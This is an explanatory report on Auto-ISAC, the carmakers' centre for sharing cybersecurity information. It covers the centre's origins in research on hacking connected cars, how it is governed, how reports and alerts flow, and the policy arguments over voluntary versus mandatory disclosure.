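# Auto-ISAC: how rival carmakers share cybersecurity information, and what it suggests for AI developers

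## What Auto-ISAC is and why carmakers founded it

Auto-ISAC (the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center) is a non-profit organisation through which makers of vehicles and vehicle parts tell one another about cybersecurity problems in connected vehicles (those that exchange data with the outside world). Fourteen carmakers founded it in August 2015. Its members own and operate it (National Council of ISACs, 2016), and many of them are direct competitors.

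Much of the information members share is about vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a product or system that an attacker could use. Most of the rest is threat information, which covers who the attackers are, what methods they use, and what technical traces they leave.

An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, is a member-run body that collects, analyses and shares security information within one industry. *Assessment of the Information Sharing and Analysis Center Model* (McCarthy, Harnett and colleagues, 2014), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US road safety regulator), describes the usual process. A member or another trusted source reports an incident. The centre's staff check the report and, in most ISACs, remove the name of whoever sent it. They then alert the other members so that they can protect their own systems, because an attack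 that hits one company may well hit similar companies later.

The ISAC model goes back to 1998, when the Clinton administration issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) and asked each critical infrastructure sector, such as banking or drinking water, to set up its own information sharing organisation. Each organisation was to assess its sector's vulnerability to cyber or physical attack, recommend a plan for removing the significant weaknesses, and propose a system for spotting and preventing major attacks. It was also to plan how the sector would raise the alarm, contain an attack in progress and restore essential services afterwards. The government left the design to the industries, and the resulting ISACs, which McCarthy and colleagues call "self-defined entities", vary a good deal.

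The financial firms' centre opened in 1999 with six member companies and had more than 4,600 by 2014. By then freight railways, bus operators, public transit agencies and shipping also had centres, and aircraft makers were setting one up, but the car industry had none. Lieu's *Auto ISAC* (2015) explained that the existing transport centres covered infrastructure such as roads, bridges and rail. Until recently, nobody had much need for a centre covering the vehicles themselves.

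### How cars became targets

The need arose because carmakers connected cars' wireless systems, which communicate with the outside world, to the previously separate internal networks that control the engine, the brakes and, in some models, the steering.

A car of the early 2010s contained dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that controlled parts such as the brakes, the door locks and the radio. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, a 2011 paper by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington, cites an estimate of up to 70 in a luxury car. Carmakers connected these units with shared wiring so that, for example, seat belts could tighten before a crash and the radio could get louder as the car sped up. But shared wiring also gives a compromised radio a path to the brakes. In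 the mid-priced sedan the team tested, an attacker who took over any one unit on the wiring could take over the whole car.

As long as the attacker had to plug something into the car, critics could reasonably shrug, and they did: a person with that kind of access can simply cut the brake lines. So the team looked for ways in from outside, and found several. A specially modified song on a CD would do it, and so would a Bluetooth connection. The most alarming route ran through the telematics unit, the built-in cellular device that handles crash reporting and remote diagnostics. The researchers phoned the car, played it an audio signal with the attack encoded in it, and gained full control of its networks. In another test they sent one command over the internet to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded. (For safety's sake the command only made the audio systems chime.)

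The university researchers could not control the steering on that car. In 2013 two other security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed video of themselves controlling both the steering and the brakes of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, according to Dark Reading's *Automobile Industry Accelerates Into Security* (2014). They started from inside each car's network, so their work showed what an intruder could do after getting in. The university researchers had already shown how to get in.

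Checkoway and colleagues also looked at why the flaws existed, and found nearly all of them where code from one company met code from another. Carmakers bought software the way they bought mechanical parts, by writing a specification and contracting for the finished component, and often never saw the source code. Sharing information about flaws can help because many carmakers buy from the same suppliers, so a bug in one supplier's product can turn up in all their cars. But each carmaker combines its parts in its own way, so a given flaw may affect only one make, model and year, leaving rivals with little they can use. Dark Reading's *Automobile Industry Gears Up For Cyber-Threat Intel-Sharing* (2015) raised both points when the industry announced its centre.

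### The 2010 research and its slow repair

General Motors made the sedan. The researchers told GM and federal regulators privately and kept the manufacturer's name out of their papers, according to the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015). They had no practical way to tell other carmakers. According to Lieu, they would have had to ask for a meeting with the right people at each one, and companies that the flaw did not directly affect might have seen no reason to listen.

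GM took about five years to fix it. The researchers had expected a quicker fix, writing in 2011 that many of the specific vulnerabilities "have or will soon be addressed". Millions of cars and trucks with GM's OnStar telematics system stayed open to attack in the meantime. Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates the complete fix to late 2014, after earlier attempts that left some vehicles exposed, which would make it somewhat under five years. Fortune (2016) repeats the five-year figure. All of these accounts rely on one investigation by the magazine *Wired*, so they do not confirm each other. But *Wired* had interviewed Karl Koscher, one of the researchers, and his old department shared the story without correcting it, so the figure is probably right to within some months.

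An Auto-ISAC probably would not have made the repair much faster. GM knew about the flaw from the start, but according to UW CSE, GM and the rest of the industry were unprepared. A central body could have told the other carmakers more in the meantime. Stefan Savage, one of the professors who led the research, stressed to Fortune that the problem was industry-wide and that the work did not show any one company's cars to be worse than another's. If so, GM's rivals were probably selling cars with comparable flaws during those years, with only the published papers to learn from.

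### From a letter to a working centre

In July 2014, two trade associations told NHTSA in a joint letter that the industry intended to pursue an ISAC, and in the middle of that month they announced the plan publicly. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers included Ford, GM and Toyota, and the Association of Global Automakers included Honda, Nissan and Subaru. Lieu writes that NHTSA had encouraged the idea, partly because of the 2010 episode. Carmakers had so far faced mostly research demonstrations and few real attacks, but they expected more than 60% of new vehicles to have an internet connection by 2017.

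Miller welcomed anything that shed light on the problem but doubted that this was the right remedy. He told Dark Reading that researchers had no trouble getting their findings out, and that the difficulty lay "in getting manufacturers to make changes". GM's slow repair, which was not yet public, tends to support his view.

NHTSA published the assessment by McCarthy and colleagues in October 2014, three months after the letter, so it can hardly have prompted the plan. It reads more like a guide to setting up an ISAC. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that other industries could adopt much of the ISAC model, and that a new ISAC could save time and money by borrowing an existing one's charter, membership agreements and fee structure. The financial firms' ISAC was the obvious one to borrow from. Annual dues across ISACs typically ran from $1,000 to $50,000.

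They also considered two alternatives, running a mailing list or joining another industry's ISAC. A mailing list has no well-defined way to manage layered, secure communication, and other industries' ISACs might be reluctant to share intelligence with it. Companies could join an existing ISAC for a modest fee, but its founders had designed its services for a different industry.

McCarthy and colleagues' assessment of whether ISACs work is thin. They judged success by how long the centres had lasted and by the fact that new industries kept founding them. These measures suggest that members find ISACs worth having, but they are not evidence that ISACs prevent attacks. Even the members' support is uncertain evidence of value, because federal money pays for some of the centres in part or in full.

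The carmakers then settled practical matters such as bylaws, vetting rules and a budget, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton helped them set up the centre. On 14 July 2015 the Alliance announced that it would open later that year (Vanian, 2015, *Automakers unite to prevent cars from being hacked*). Suppliers could join only once it had matured. Jon Allen of Booz Allen Hamilton told Dark Reading that many industries set up an ISAC only after they have been attacked, and that carmakers were acting early.

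About a week later, Miller and Valasek revealed that they could take control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely. They got in through its Uconnect entertainment system and could kill the engine and disable the brakes, SecurityWeek reported. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the agency received the researchers' written report on 20 July, the cellular provider closed the open port they had used on 22 July, and Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July. The company filed it under government pressure, according to Matthews (2015) in *Jeep Hack*. It offered owners new software on a USB drive, as a download or at a dealer. By July 2017 it had repaired 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

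The contrast with GM is striking, but an outside tester had found a potential vulnerability in Fiat Chrysler's radios in January 2014, eighteen months before the recall, according to the chronology that FCA US (2015) submitted on the day of the recall. Carmakers had no common place to report such a finding at the time. NHTSA now wanted to know whether the radios' manufacturer, Harman, had supplied similar units for other vehicles, a question that an ISAC could help settle quickly. Krisher (2015) reported that Harman said on 4 August that its other entertainment systems did not have the flaw.

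The Jeep demonstration did not prompt Auto-ISAC, since the letter to NHTSA came a year before it and the formal announcement came days before it. The demonstration doesn't seem to have sped the carmakers up either. They incorporated the centre in August 2015 and had it fully operational in January 2016, according to Auto-ISAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, slightly later than the July announcement had promised.

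### Who belongs to it

All fourteen founders were original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), companies that build and sell complete vehicles. They all made light-duty vehicles, meaning cars and smaller trucks. According to Security Magazine, a fifteenth carmaker had joined by early 2016. The members opened the centre to suppliers and makers of heavy trucks during 2016, and to commercial fleets and carriers in 2017. Six companies, including Intel and Hitachi, joined in March 2018 (Auto-ISAC, 2018).

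The most recent counts are about 80 members. In its press releases, Auto-ISAC (2025) reported "more than 80 members globally" in November 2024 and 80 companies in April 2025, then welcomed Garmin and PlusAI, which develops software for driverless trucks, that July. An undated announcement of joint work with the ENX Association, which runs a security assessment scheme for the car industry's supply chain, also puts Auto-ISAC's membership at more than 80 organisations.

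This growth has hardly changed the members' share of cars. They already accounted for 98% of vehicles on US roads in April 2016, according to their chairman, and they now claim more than 99% of light-duty vehicles in North America. The newcomers are mostly companies that supply parts and code for those cars. Adding suppliers may be more useful than adding carmakers, given where Checkoway and colleagues found the flaws.

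### Why antitrust law takes an interest

An organisation in which nearly every carmaker in a market talks to its rivals raises concerns under antitrust law, which protects competition. If competitors share prices, costs or future product plans, which lawyers call competitively sensitive information, each can predict what the others will do and has less reason to undercut or outdo them, even without a signed agreement. A report about a software flaw is mostly harmless, but it can contain sensitive facts. For example, a warning about a part in an unreleased model could reveal to rivals who supplies the part and when the model is due. Companies that discuss a careless supplier might also agree to stop buying from it, and a joint boycott is a separate antitrust problem. Carmakers were concerned about legal risk from the outset. When the Alliance announced the centre in July 2015, its vice president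 Robert Strassburger asked the government for "legal protections that facilitate cyber security information sharing", according to Vanian's report. That request was broad enough to include antitrust.

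## How a report passes from one manufacturer to its rivals

Auto-ISAC follows the usual ISAC process of report, check and alert. It labels the information with a colour that limits how far recipients may share it. Most public information about this procedure comes from Auto-ISAC and its officers, so it is better evidence of the intended process than of what happens in practice.

### Who may join and who decides

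Auto-ISAC admits vehicle manufacturers (OEMs), suppliers whose products or services give vehicles some function, and commercial fleets and carriers that depend on vehicles to deliver goods or services. The published rules exclude suppliers and fleets that a government body controls, directly or indirectly, but might not bind manufacturers in the same way. In September 2023 the members were 30 manufacturers and 46 suppliers and commercial vehicle companies (Auto-ISAC, 2023).

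Security vendors, researchers, trade associations, government agencies and investors cannot join Auto-ISAC as members, but it offers them partnerships. A security company can apply to become a strategic partner, which is free but requires approval, a non-disclosure agreement and a promise not to push its products overtly. Agencies, universities and trade associations can become community partners without approval or a formal agreement. They get a daily newsletter and invitations to a monthly call and a yearly summit. NHTSA and the FBI are both community partners. Auto-ISAC probably keeps these groups out of full membership so that members will speak candidly. A security company could treat news of a member's flaw as a sales lead, and members would probably share less if a regulator were listening.

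Dues depend on a company's revenue, and Auto-ISAC gives the amounts only on request. In 2022 it approved a new tier for smaller companies (Auto-ISAC, *Driving a Secure Future*, 2022). Dues, events and other support from members and partners fund Auto-ISAC. Its *Enhancing Automotive Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that the organisation had 18 full-time employees. NHTSA has helped fund its training courses.

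A ten-seat board with two-year terms sets strategy, and an executive director runs daily operations. Auto-ISAC requires OEMs to hold more than half of the seats and other members at least 30%, so OEMs hold six or seven. Only OEMs can serve as chair, vice chair, secretary and treasurer. The heads of the supplier, commercial vehicle and European groups each have a seat, and the remaining three are open to any member.

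Until the end of 2022 the board had 24 members, 20 of them from OEMs. According to a slide presentation from that year, *Auto-ISAC Overview*, by Davis, a Toyota executive who was then chairman, a board that large had trouble reaching a quorum and a majority. The smaller board that replaced it gives companies other than OEMs a larger share of the votes. Suppliers are still a minority on the board, although they outnumber OEMs among Auto-ISAC's members and many vulnerability reports presumably concern their products.

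### From submission to alert

A member submits its report through a secure online portal. Auto-ISAC asks for threat intelligence, potential vulnerabilities, incident reports with the lessons learned, and good ways to reduce risks. The member decides how much to include. In 2022, Auto-ISAC launched a system that lets computers automatically exchange technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, in a standard format. Members can also start an exchange by asking for information about an event or a security practice.

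Outsiders can also send in findings, which Auto-ISAC may use in its intelligence reports. But it does not pay for discoveries or run coordinated disclosure, in which a go-between helps the finder of a flaw and the manufacturer agree on when to publish. The researchers who broke into the GM sedan in 2010 could now write to a single organization to warn the rest of the industry, but they would still have to deal with GM themselves.

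Auto-ISAC shares a member's report without the member's name unless the member chooses to include it. A staff coordinator helps members who have questions or concerns about a submission, so at least some employees can presumably find out who sent each report. Other members can still identify an unnamed sender if the report describes a part that only one carmaker uses, and removing such details may leave them with too little information to act on.

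Staff then analyse the report. *Cybersecurity Preparedness Through Collaboration* (Francy, Thompson and Garback, 2026) describes this work as validation, context and recommendations, which presumably means checking that the problem is real, working out whom it might affect and suggesting what to do. All three work for Auto-ISAC, Francy as its executive director. According to Davis, the intelligence team had six people in 2022: four analysts, a senior specialist and a manager. The team also draws on material from governments, academics, security vendors, the open internet and the dark web. Six people can hardly test every carmaker's parts, so they probably depend on the sender or the supplier for much of the technical confirmation.

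The resulting alert usually describes the threat or vulnerability, assesses its severity and impact, and gives advice on how to reduce the danger or prevent a repeat. Members receive it through the portal. Auto-ISAC also sends members and partners a daily digest of public information, and compiles a weekly report that includes members-only intelligence. In the year to September 2022, it shared 596 reports through its online platforms and issued 60 members-only reports. These figures don't show how many of the reports began with a member's submission.

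Members can then discuss an alert in working groups. The main group for vehicle flaws is the Product Working Group, where security engineers and intelligence analysts from rival companies examine vulnerabilities together. Another group deals with office computers and factory systems. Chief information security officers have their own monthly discussion, in which 31 companies took part in 2023. Auto-ISAC's meeting slides open with an antitrust warning against discussing prices or future product plans.

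### How far the information may travel

Auto-ISAC labels its information under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a scheme of four colours that indicate how far a recipient may share it. Whoever shares the information picks the label. Davis reproduced the US Department of Homeland Security's definitions, in which the most open level was called WHITE. By September 2023 Auto-ISAC had adopted a newer version of the protocol, in which that level is called CLEAR.

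| Label | When to use it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Misuse could harm privacy, reputation or operations, and nobody else can do anything useful with the information | Only the people in the meeting or conversation where the sender disclosed it |
| AMBER | Recipients need help from others to act on it, but it could do harm outside the organisations involved | The recipient's own organisation, plus clients or customers who need it to protect themselves |
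| GREEN | It would help the wider community to know | Peers and partner organisations in the sector, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR (formerly WHITE) | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse | Anyone, subject to copyright |

A label cannot stop anyone from forwarding a document, and even security professionals mix up the labels. Auto-ISAC marked its slides for a public call in September 2023 as CLEAR, but described them on the same pages as "Sensitive and Confidential". A guest from the federal cybersecurity agency had marked several slides AMBER, and they went onto the public website with the rest. Publishing them hardly mattered, because they mostly listed advisories that were already public.

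Labels can also become less restrictive over time. Auto-ISAC's *Automotive Cybersecurity Best Practices Executive Summary* (2019) set out a schedule for releasing its security best-practice guides. For the first three months, a guide was AMBER and only members could read it. From three to nine months, it was GREEN and others in the industry could request a copy. After that, if the board agreed, it became WHITE and went on the website. A similar schedule could suit vulnerabilities, which are most dangerous to publicise before companies have fixed them.

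No government agency or police force can see the data a member has submitted unless that member approves in advance. With approval, Auto-ISAC will give a sanitised version to government departments that need to know. The approval requirement matters to carmakers because NHTSA can order recalls. But it limits only what Auto-ISAC hands over, so carmakers must still report safety defects to NHTSA themselves, and a private organisation's rule cannot override a court order.

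### An invented example: one faulty part, four carmakers

Suppose a supplier sells the same telematics unit to four carmakers, A, B, C and D, and all five companies belong to Auto-ISAC. Engineers at A discover that the unit accepts software updates over the cellular network without checking who sent them, so an attacker could install their own software.

At this point A knows that its cars have a problem, but it may not know who else buys the unit. The supplier knows who all four customers are but has not heard about the flaw, and neither have B, C and D.

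Manufacturer A first tells the supplier, as it would without Auto-ISAC, because the supplier has to write the fix. The supplier now realises that its other customers may have the same problem. It could warn them, but may want to have a fix ready before admitting the fault. A would like to warn them too, but its contract with the supplier may forbid it to reveal technical details of the unit. Such obstacles are common enough that Auto-ISAC's Legal Working Group produced a "release document" in 2022 to help members share sooner despite existing contracts, according to Auto-ISAC.

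With the contract problem settled, A submits a report to Auto-ISAC's staff through the portal. A identifies the unit and the software version, explains how the attack works, and keeps the default anonymity. It doesn't say which of its models contain the unit, because one of them is not yet on sale and naming it would reveal A's product plans.

The staff then check the report. With A's agreement, they ask the supplier which versions have the flaw and learn that every unit from the past three years does. They rate the flaw as severe because an attacker could exploit it remotely. While the supplier works on a fix, the staff recommend asking cellular providers to block the connection the attack needs, much as the Jeep's provider did in 2015. They label the alert AMBER and send it to all members.

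Now B, C and D learn about the flaw, and each learns something different about its own cars:

- B finds the unit in two of its models, with a direct path from the unit to the brakes. It has an emergency.
- C finds the unit too, but its cars have a separate computer that filters messages between the unit and the brakes. An attacker could track C's cars but probably not stop them.
- D bought its units four years ago, and they run an older version without the flaw. It can stand down after an afternoon's work.

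The severity rating in the alert was right for B and too high for C and D. Auto-ISAC could not have known that, since each carmaker had kept its designs private. So an alert saves a company the work of discovering a flaw, but the company still has to determine how the flaw affects its own vehicles.

B does not know who sent the report. But if it knows who else buys the unit, it can narrow the list to A, C, D, the supplier and possibly an outside researcher. Default anonymity protects the sender less when so few companies could have found the problem.

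The supplier is more exposed than A. The alert has to identify the telematics unit so that B can look for it, so every member learns that this supplier sold a product with a serious flaw. Some of those members make competing units. The supplier therefore has reason to want a say in how Auto-ISAC words its alerts, but suppliers are in the minority on the board.

Engineers from B and C take the alert to the Product Working Group. B reports that blocking the connection also cut off automatic crash calls in some of its cars, and C suggests a narrower block that leaves the calls working. If they treat the conversation as RED, participants can't share the details outside the meeting. A can stay silent, or give up its anonymity and explain how it ran its tests. Nobody should mention which future models will use the unit or propose that the carmakers drop the supplier together.

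Auto-ISAC has told NHTSA nothing, and will not unless A approves. But B concludes that the flaw is a safety defect and files a recall, which reveals it to NHTSA, B's customers and any attackers who follow the news. NHTSA can then ask the supplier who else bought the unit, as it wanted to ask about Harman's radios after the Jeep recall. The access rule has kept A's submission private, but the government has still learned of the flaw through B's recall.

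By then C has had some weeks to prepare its own repair. Without the alert, it might have learned of the flaw from B's recall, at the same time as attackers did. Once most of the cars have the supplier's fix, Auto-ISAC can issue a GREEN version of the alert to its partners or a CLEAR one to the public.

### Guides, attack methods and software inventories

Auto-ISAC also publishes material that doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a flaw. The oldest is its set of best practice guides, which it began in 2016 with seven topics:

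- incident response
- collaboration with third parties
- governance
- risk assessment and management
- awareness and training
- threat detection, monitoring and analysis
- the security development lifecycle, meaning security work at each stage of building a product

Companies can adopt as much or as little of the guides as they like. Auto-ISAC calls them "aspirational" and does not use them to check or grade anyone. The group that worked on the first set included more than 140 representatives of member companies.

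Auto-ISAC released a revised set of guides in April 2025, after two years of work, reducing the number from seven to five (Auto-ISAC, 2025). One guide now covers governance, risk and compliance, and a new guide to management and operations covers how companies handle vulnerabilities. Training and secure development still have separate guides. The fifth covers risks from suppliers and other third parties, the area where Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the flaws in the sedan they studied.

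In March 2024 Auto-ISAC launched the Automotive Threat Matrix, a catalogue of methods for attacking vehicles (Auto-ISAC, 2024). It is modelled on ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The matrix lists 14 attacker goals, called tactics, and the techniques for achieving each one. Entries come from confirmed attacks and reproducible research.

Francy and colleagues show how an analyst would use the matrix on a real flaw from 2014. The attacker forces an encrypted connection to fall back on an older, insecure protocol, which lets them read traffic on the network and find unprotected login details in it. Each of the three steps matches a numbered technique in the matrix. If two carmakers describe an attack by its numbers, they can tell at once whether they mean the same thing, even if their engineers use different words. Non-members can join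 the group that maintains the matrix and reviews proposed changes.

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a piece of software, including code the developer took from elsewhere. In February 2025 Auto-ISAC published a report on how the car industry can make and use such lists, the result of several years' work by 54 carmakers and suppliers. The lists help companies like B, C and D find out whether they have the faulty part when an alert arrives. They would help even more if the flaw were in a small piece of shared code inside several suppliers' products, because a carmaker might not otherwise know the code was there.

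Auto-ISAC also runs yearly drills in which members talk through an imaginary attack. In March 2022, some members joined Cyber Storm VIII, a three-day national exercise with more than 2,000 participants.

The organisation has also expanded beyond the United States. It appointed a European director in 2021 and set up an office in Stuttgart. In October 2022 it agreed with the European trade associations for carmakers and suppliers to create a central hub for sharing in Europe. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, treats Auto-ISAC's practice as a model, devoting an appendix to it in its guidance on sharing vehicle threat information (ITU, 2023).

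Japan has its own centre, J-Auto-ISAC. Auto-ISAC reported that the two centres signed a memorandum in October 2023, under which they coordinate their work and their members meet to discuss emerging problems. Toyota, Honda and several other Japanese companies belong to the American centre directly. The memorandum does not merge the two memberships, so a company that belongs only to the Japanese centre may not see an AMBER alert from the American one.

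## Four views on sharing security information among rivals

Hardly anyone argues that a carmaker should keep a dangerous flaw to itself, but people disagree about whom it should tell, and about whether companies will disclose flaws without legal protection or a legal duty. Some hold more than one of the four views below. The carmakers' trade association, for example, defends voluntary sharing and lobbies for the law that protects it.

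### Companies speak freely only among peers

Auto-ISAC keeps members anonymous by default and limits what government may see. These rules reflect a belief that confidentiality makes companies candid. If a lawyer looking for clients could obtain a carmaker's report of a flaw, the carmaker's own lawyers would probably tell it to write as little as possible. The rules should get more information to the engineers who can fix the problem, although the public learns less.

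NHTSA has supported this approach from the beginning. Its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, told members in the September 2022 *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote* that sharing was vital but not intuitive, because "working with one's rivals doesn't come naturally". She also said they had a selfish reason to share, because a single attack could destroy the public's trust. If buyers then lost faith in connected cars generally, carmakers with good security would lose sales too.

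In a 2016 overview of its cybersecurity work, NHTSA also argued that the companies making vehicles and parts are better placed than anyone else to spot the weaknesses in their products. It hoped that, as Auto-ISAC matured, companies would find more of those weaknesses while still designing the car. Binding rules looked less promising to the agency, which told Congress in January 2016 that cyber risks changed so quickly that guidelines could be an appropriate next step. In an agreement with the agency that month, 18 carmakers undertook to promote voluntary sharing through Auto-ISAC, extend it to countermeasures, and bring in suppliers.

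The guidelines followed in 2016, and NHTSA updated them in 2022, but neither edition is binding. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), NHTSA recommended that the industry find ways to adopt lessons faster, "such as participation in the Auto-ISAC". The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the new edition "still includes a strong suggestion" to share information about potential attacks through the Auto-ISAC.

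Before finalising the update, NHTSA received comments from 38 organisations and individuals. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association formed in 2020 when two carmakers' groups merged, asked for a section on emerging risks that would encourage the whole industry to work out best practices together. Amazon Web Services wanted companies to collaborate on identifying attacks that nobody had considered at the design stage. NHTSA responded with one new recommendation, that the industry should collaborate to develop defences and best practices as new risks emerge, but it left the companies to decide how.

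The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in *Cybersecurity*, presents Auto-ISAC as the industry's own forum. In an undated briefing, the Alliance adds that carmakers must remain "nimble and adaptive" as threats change. It also notes there that NHTSA has used its legal powers to order recalls over security flaws. The Alliance can therefore argue that the public doesn't have to rely on goodwill alone, because NHTSA already deals with dangerous defects, while Auto-ISAC handles the much larger amount of information that never amounts to a defect.

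NHTSA's support deserves some weight because the agency sells no cars. But it helped set up Auto-ISAC and has paid for some of its training, so it is not neutral either. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about candour, because the reports that would support it are confidential.

### Sharing needs legal protection

Many business groups say companies need both a private forum and assurance that they won't face lawsuits or antitrust charges for using it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) gives some of that assurance, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year renewal. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, led the effort, and the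 US Chamber of Commerce also signed.

The groups' main argument was about speed. They wrote that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so fast that the time between discovering a weakness and using it in an attack has collapsed. Defenders have to share information just as fast, and the groups said defenders can do so only if they are certain of the law. If an engineer can write a warning in an afternoon but the company's lawyers need two weeks to approve it, attackers may well find the flaw before the warning goes out.

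Earlier letters gave more of the reasoning. In May 2025 the Protecting America's Cyber Networks Coalition (2025) argued that sharing raises attackers' costs, because once defenders know what to look for, attackers have to invest in new tools or find other victims. The coalition credited the 2015 Act with encouraging ISACs to form or expand in several industries, and listed protections relating to antitrust, regulation and public disclosure. In September 2025, business groups warned in a letter published by SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, that without the Act companies "may be less willing to share cyber threat information for fear of legal exposure".

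In Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association CISA 2015 CR Letter*, apparently from 2026, 23 associations warned that a gap in protection could force companies to "pause or reassess information-sharing relationships". They said it would also endanger GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse in which companies and government agencies work together to find and patch vulnerabilities.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby, signed both the May 2025 letter and this later one, so it wants the protection. The financial and health industries' ISACs also signed the May 2025 letter, but Auto-ISAC did not. It may simply prefer to leave lobbying to the trade association.

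These letters are lobbying documents, and companies have good reason to ask for protection from lawsuits whether or not they would stop sharing without it. The history doesn't settle whether they need it either. The financial firms' ISAC had thousands of members before the 2015 Act, and the carmakers incorporated theirs four months before Congress passed the Act in December 2015, so companies can set up an ISAC without the law. But the carmakers had asked for legal protection in July 2015, and their centre was not fully operational until January 2016, a few weeks after they got it. Companies can also join an ISAC without sharing much.

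The fight in Congress offers little evidence on whether companies need protection in order to share, because it is partly about a separate issue. Senator Rand Paul, who has objected to a long renewal, wants new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he says has threatened free speech. According to Starks, Paul has tied his support to those limits.

### Regulators and the public must know

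Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal believed carmakers had not earned so much trust. Markey's staff had questioned the manufacturers for *Tracking & Hacking*, a report published in February 2015. Only two of 16 companies had developed any ability to detect and respond to an attack as it happened. Most customers did not know that their cars collected information and sent it to third parties, according to Blumenthal's office in *Sens. Blumenthal, Markey Introduce Legislation to Protect Drivers*.

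The two senators introduced their bill on 21 July 2015, a week after the carmakers formally announced their centre. Blumenthal said carmakers had "left cars unlocked to hackers" in a rush to sell new features. Miller and Valasek, who had just shown they could hack a Jeep remotely, called in the press release for technology to monitor, log and detect attacks.

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SPY Car Act of 2015*, had three main security provisions:

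- Carmakers would take reasonable measures to protect every point of entry to a car's electronics, separate the software that can affect the driver's control from the rest, and test the result.
- Every car with such an entry point would be able to detect, report and stop hacking attempts immediately.
- A "cyber dashboard" on the window label would show buyers how far the car's security and privacy protections went beyond the legal minimum.

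A violation of the security standards could have cost up to $5,000. NHTSA would have had up to three years to write the final rules, and carmakers another two years before new cars had to comply. A wait of up to five years somewhat supports the argument that regulation moves too slowly for this problem, although the bill also required NHTSA to review its rules at least every three years.

The bill was tough, but it did not require carmakers to tell NHTSA or the public about vulnerabilities. It required cars to "report" hacking attempts but did not specify to whom. The bill did not pass. Its last major action was its introduction, according to ProPublica's page on the *SPY Car Act of 2015*, and similar bills, including the U.S. Senate's *SPY Car Act of 2017*, appeared in two other Congresses.

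In a later round of questions to 18 carmakers in 2015, the senators welcomed the "concrete steps" that many had begun to take, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal, Markey Continue Investigation of Automotive Cybersecurity and Privacy Practices*. But by 2019 they were asking more directly about disclosure. That August they complained to NHTSA of a "lack of publicly-available information" about vulnerabilities and how companies handled them, according to EPIC's *Senators Press NHTSA on Dangers of Internet-Connected Cars* (2019). EPIC, a privacy group, wanted national safety standards for connected cars. The president of another advocacy group, quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Senators Call for Kill Switch for Connected Cars*, argued that carmakers should be as honest with regulators and the public as with their investors. Ford, for instance, had told investors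 that it had been a target of attacks and expected more.

NHTSA replied in December 2019 that it knew of no malicious hacking attempt that had created a safety concern. In a June 2020 letter (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2020), the senators pointed out that this answer left out flaws that researchers had demonstrated in cars on the road, including remote hacks of Teslas and a BMW. They added that it relied on "the goodwill of those who have reported these risks". Others who find flaws might not act as responsibly as those researchers did.

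The letter's most practical argument was about over-the-air software updates. Owners know something was wrong when a repair requires a visit to the dealer, but a carmaker can fix a car remotely without much public notice. The senators saw no sign that NHTSA was making sure people found out about these fixes. They wanted carmakers to be "publicly accountable for all safety-related defects no matter how they are fixed". They also asked whether carmakers had any process for notifying NHTSA of vulnerabilities. Auto-ISAC had then been running for more than four years, yet two senators who followed the subject closely could not tell what information about vulnerabilities NHTSA was receiving.

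Carmakers can reply that US law already requires them to report safety defects. NHTSA is careful not to weaken that duty, and in 2022 it declined to define terms such as "end-of-life" in its guidance, partly because a definition might seem to limit companies' responsibilities. But manufacturers are the first to judge whether a flaw is a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler's recall came eighteen months after the first warning about its radios.

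UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, narrows that discretion. It requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and handling security risks from a vehicle's design through its years on the road. A national approval authority must certify the system before it can approve the carmaker's new models. At least once a year, the carmaker must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate.

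The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan applies it too. The United States does not, because it lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Even this regulation gives the senators only part of what they wanted, because the reports go to the authorities, and the public and rival carmakers have no right to see them. The regulation does provide a rough test of the fear that mandatory reporting would make companies stop talking to one another. In October 2022, three months after the EU began to apply it, Auto-ISAC and the European trade associations agreed to set up their sharing hub. Mandatory reporting did not stop them from planning a forum, although companies may still have become more guarded about what they say in it.

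### A closed forum can weaken competition on safety

Antitrust authorities start from the principle that companies compete on safety as well as price. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected the defence, reasoning that competition benefits "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as cost. In guidelines they issued in 2000 and withdrew in 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission warned that collaboration among competitors could reduce quality and innovation as well as raise prices. The European Commission acted on the same concern in 2021, when it fined German carmakers for agreeing not to outdo one another in cleaning diesel exhaust.

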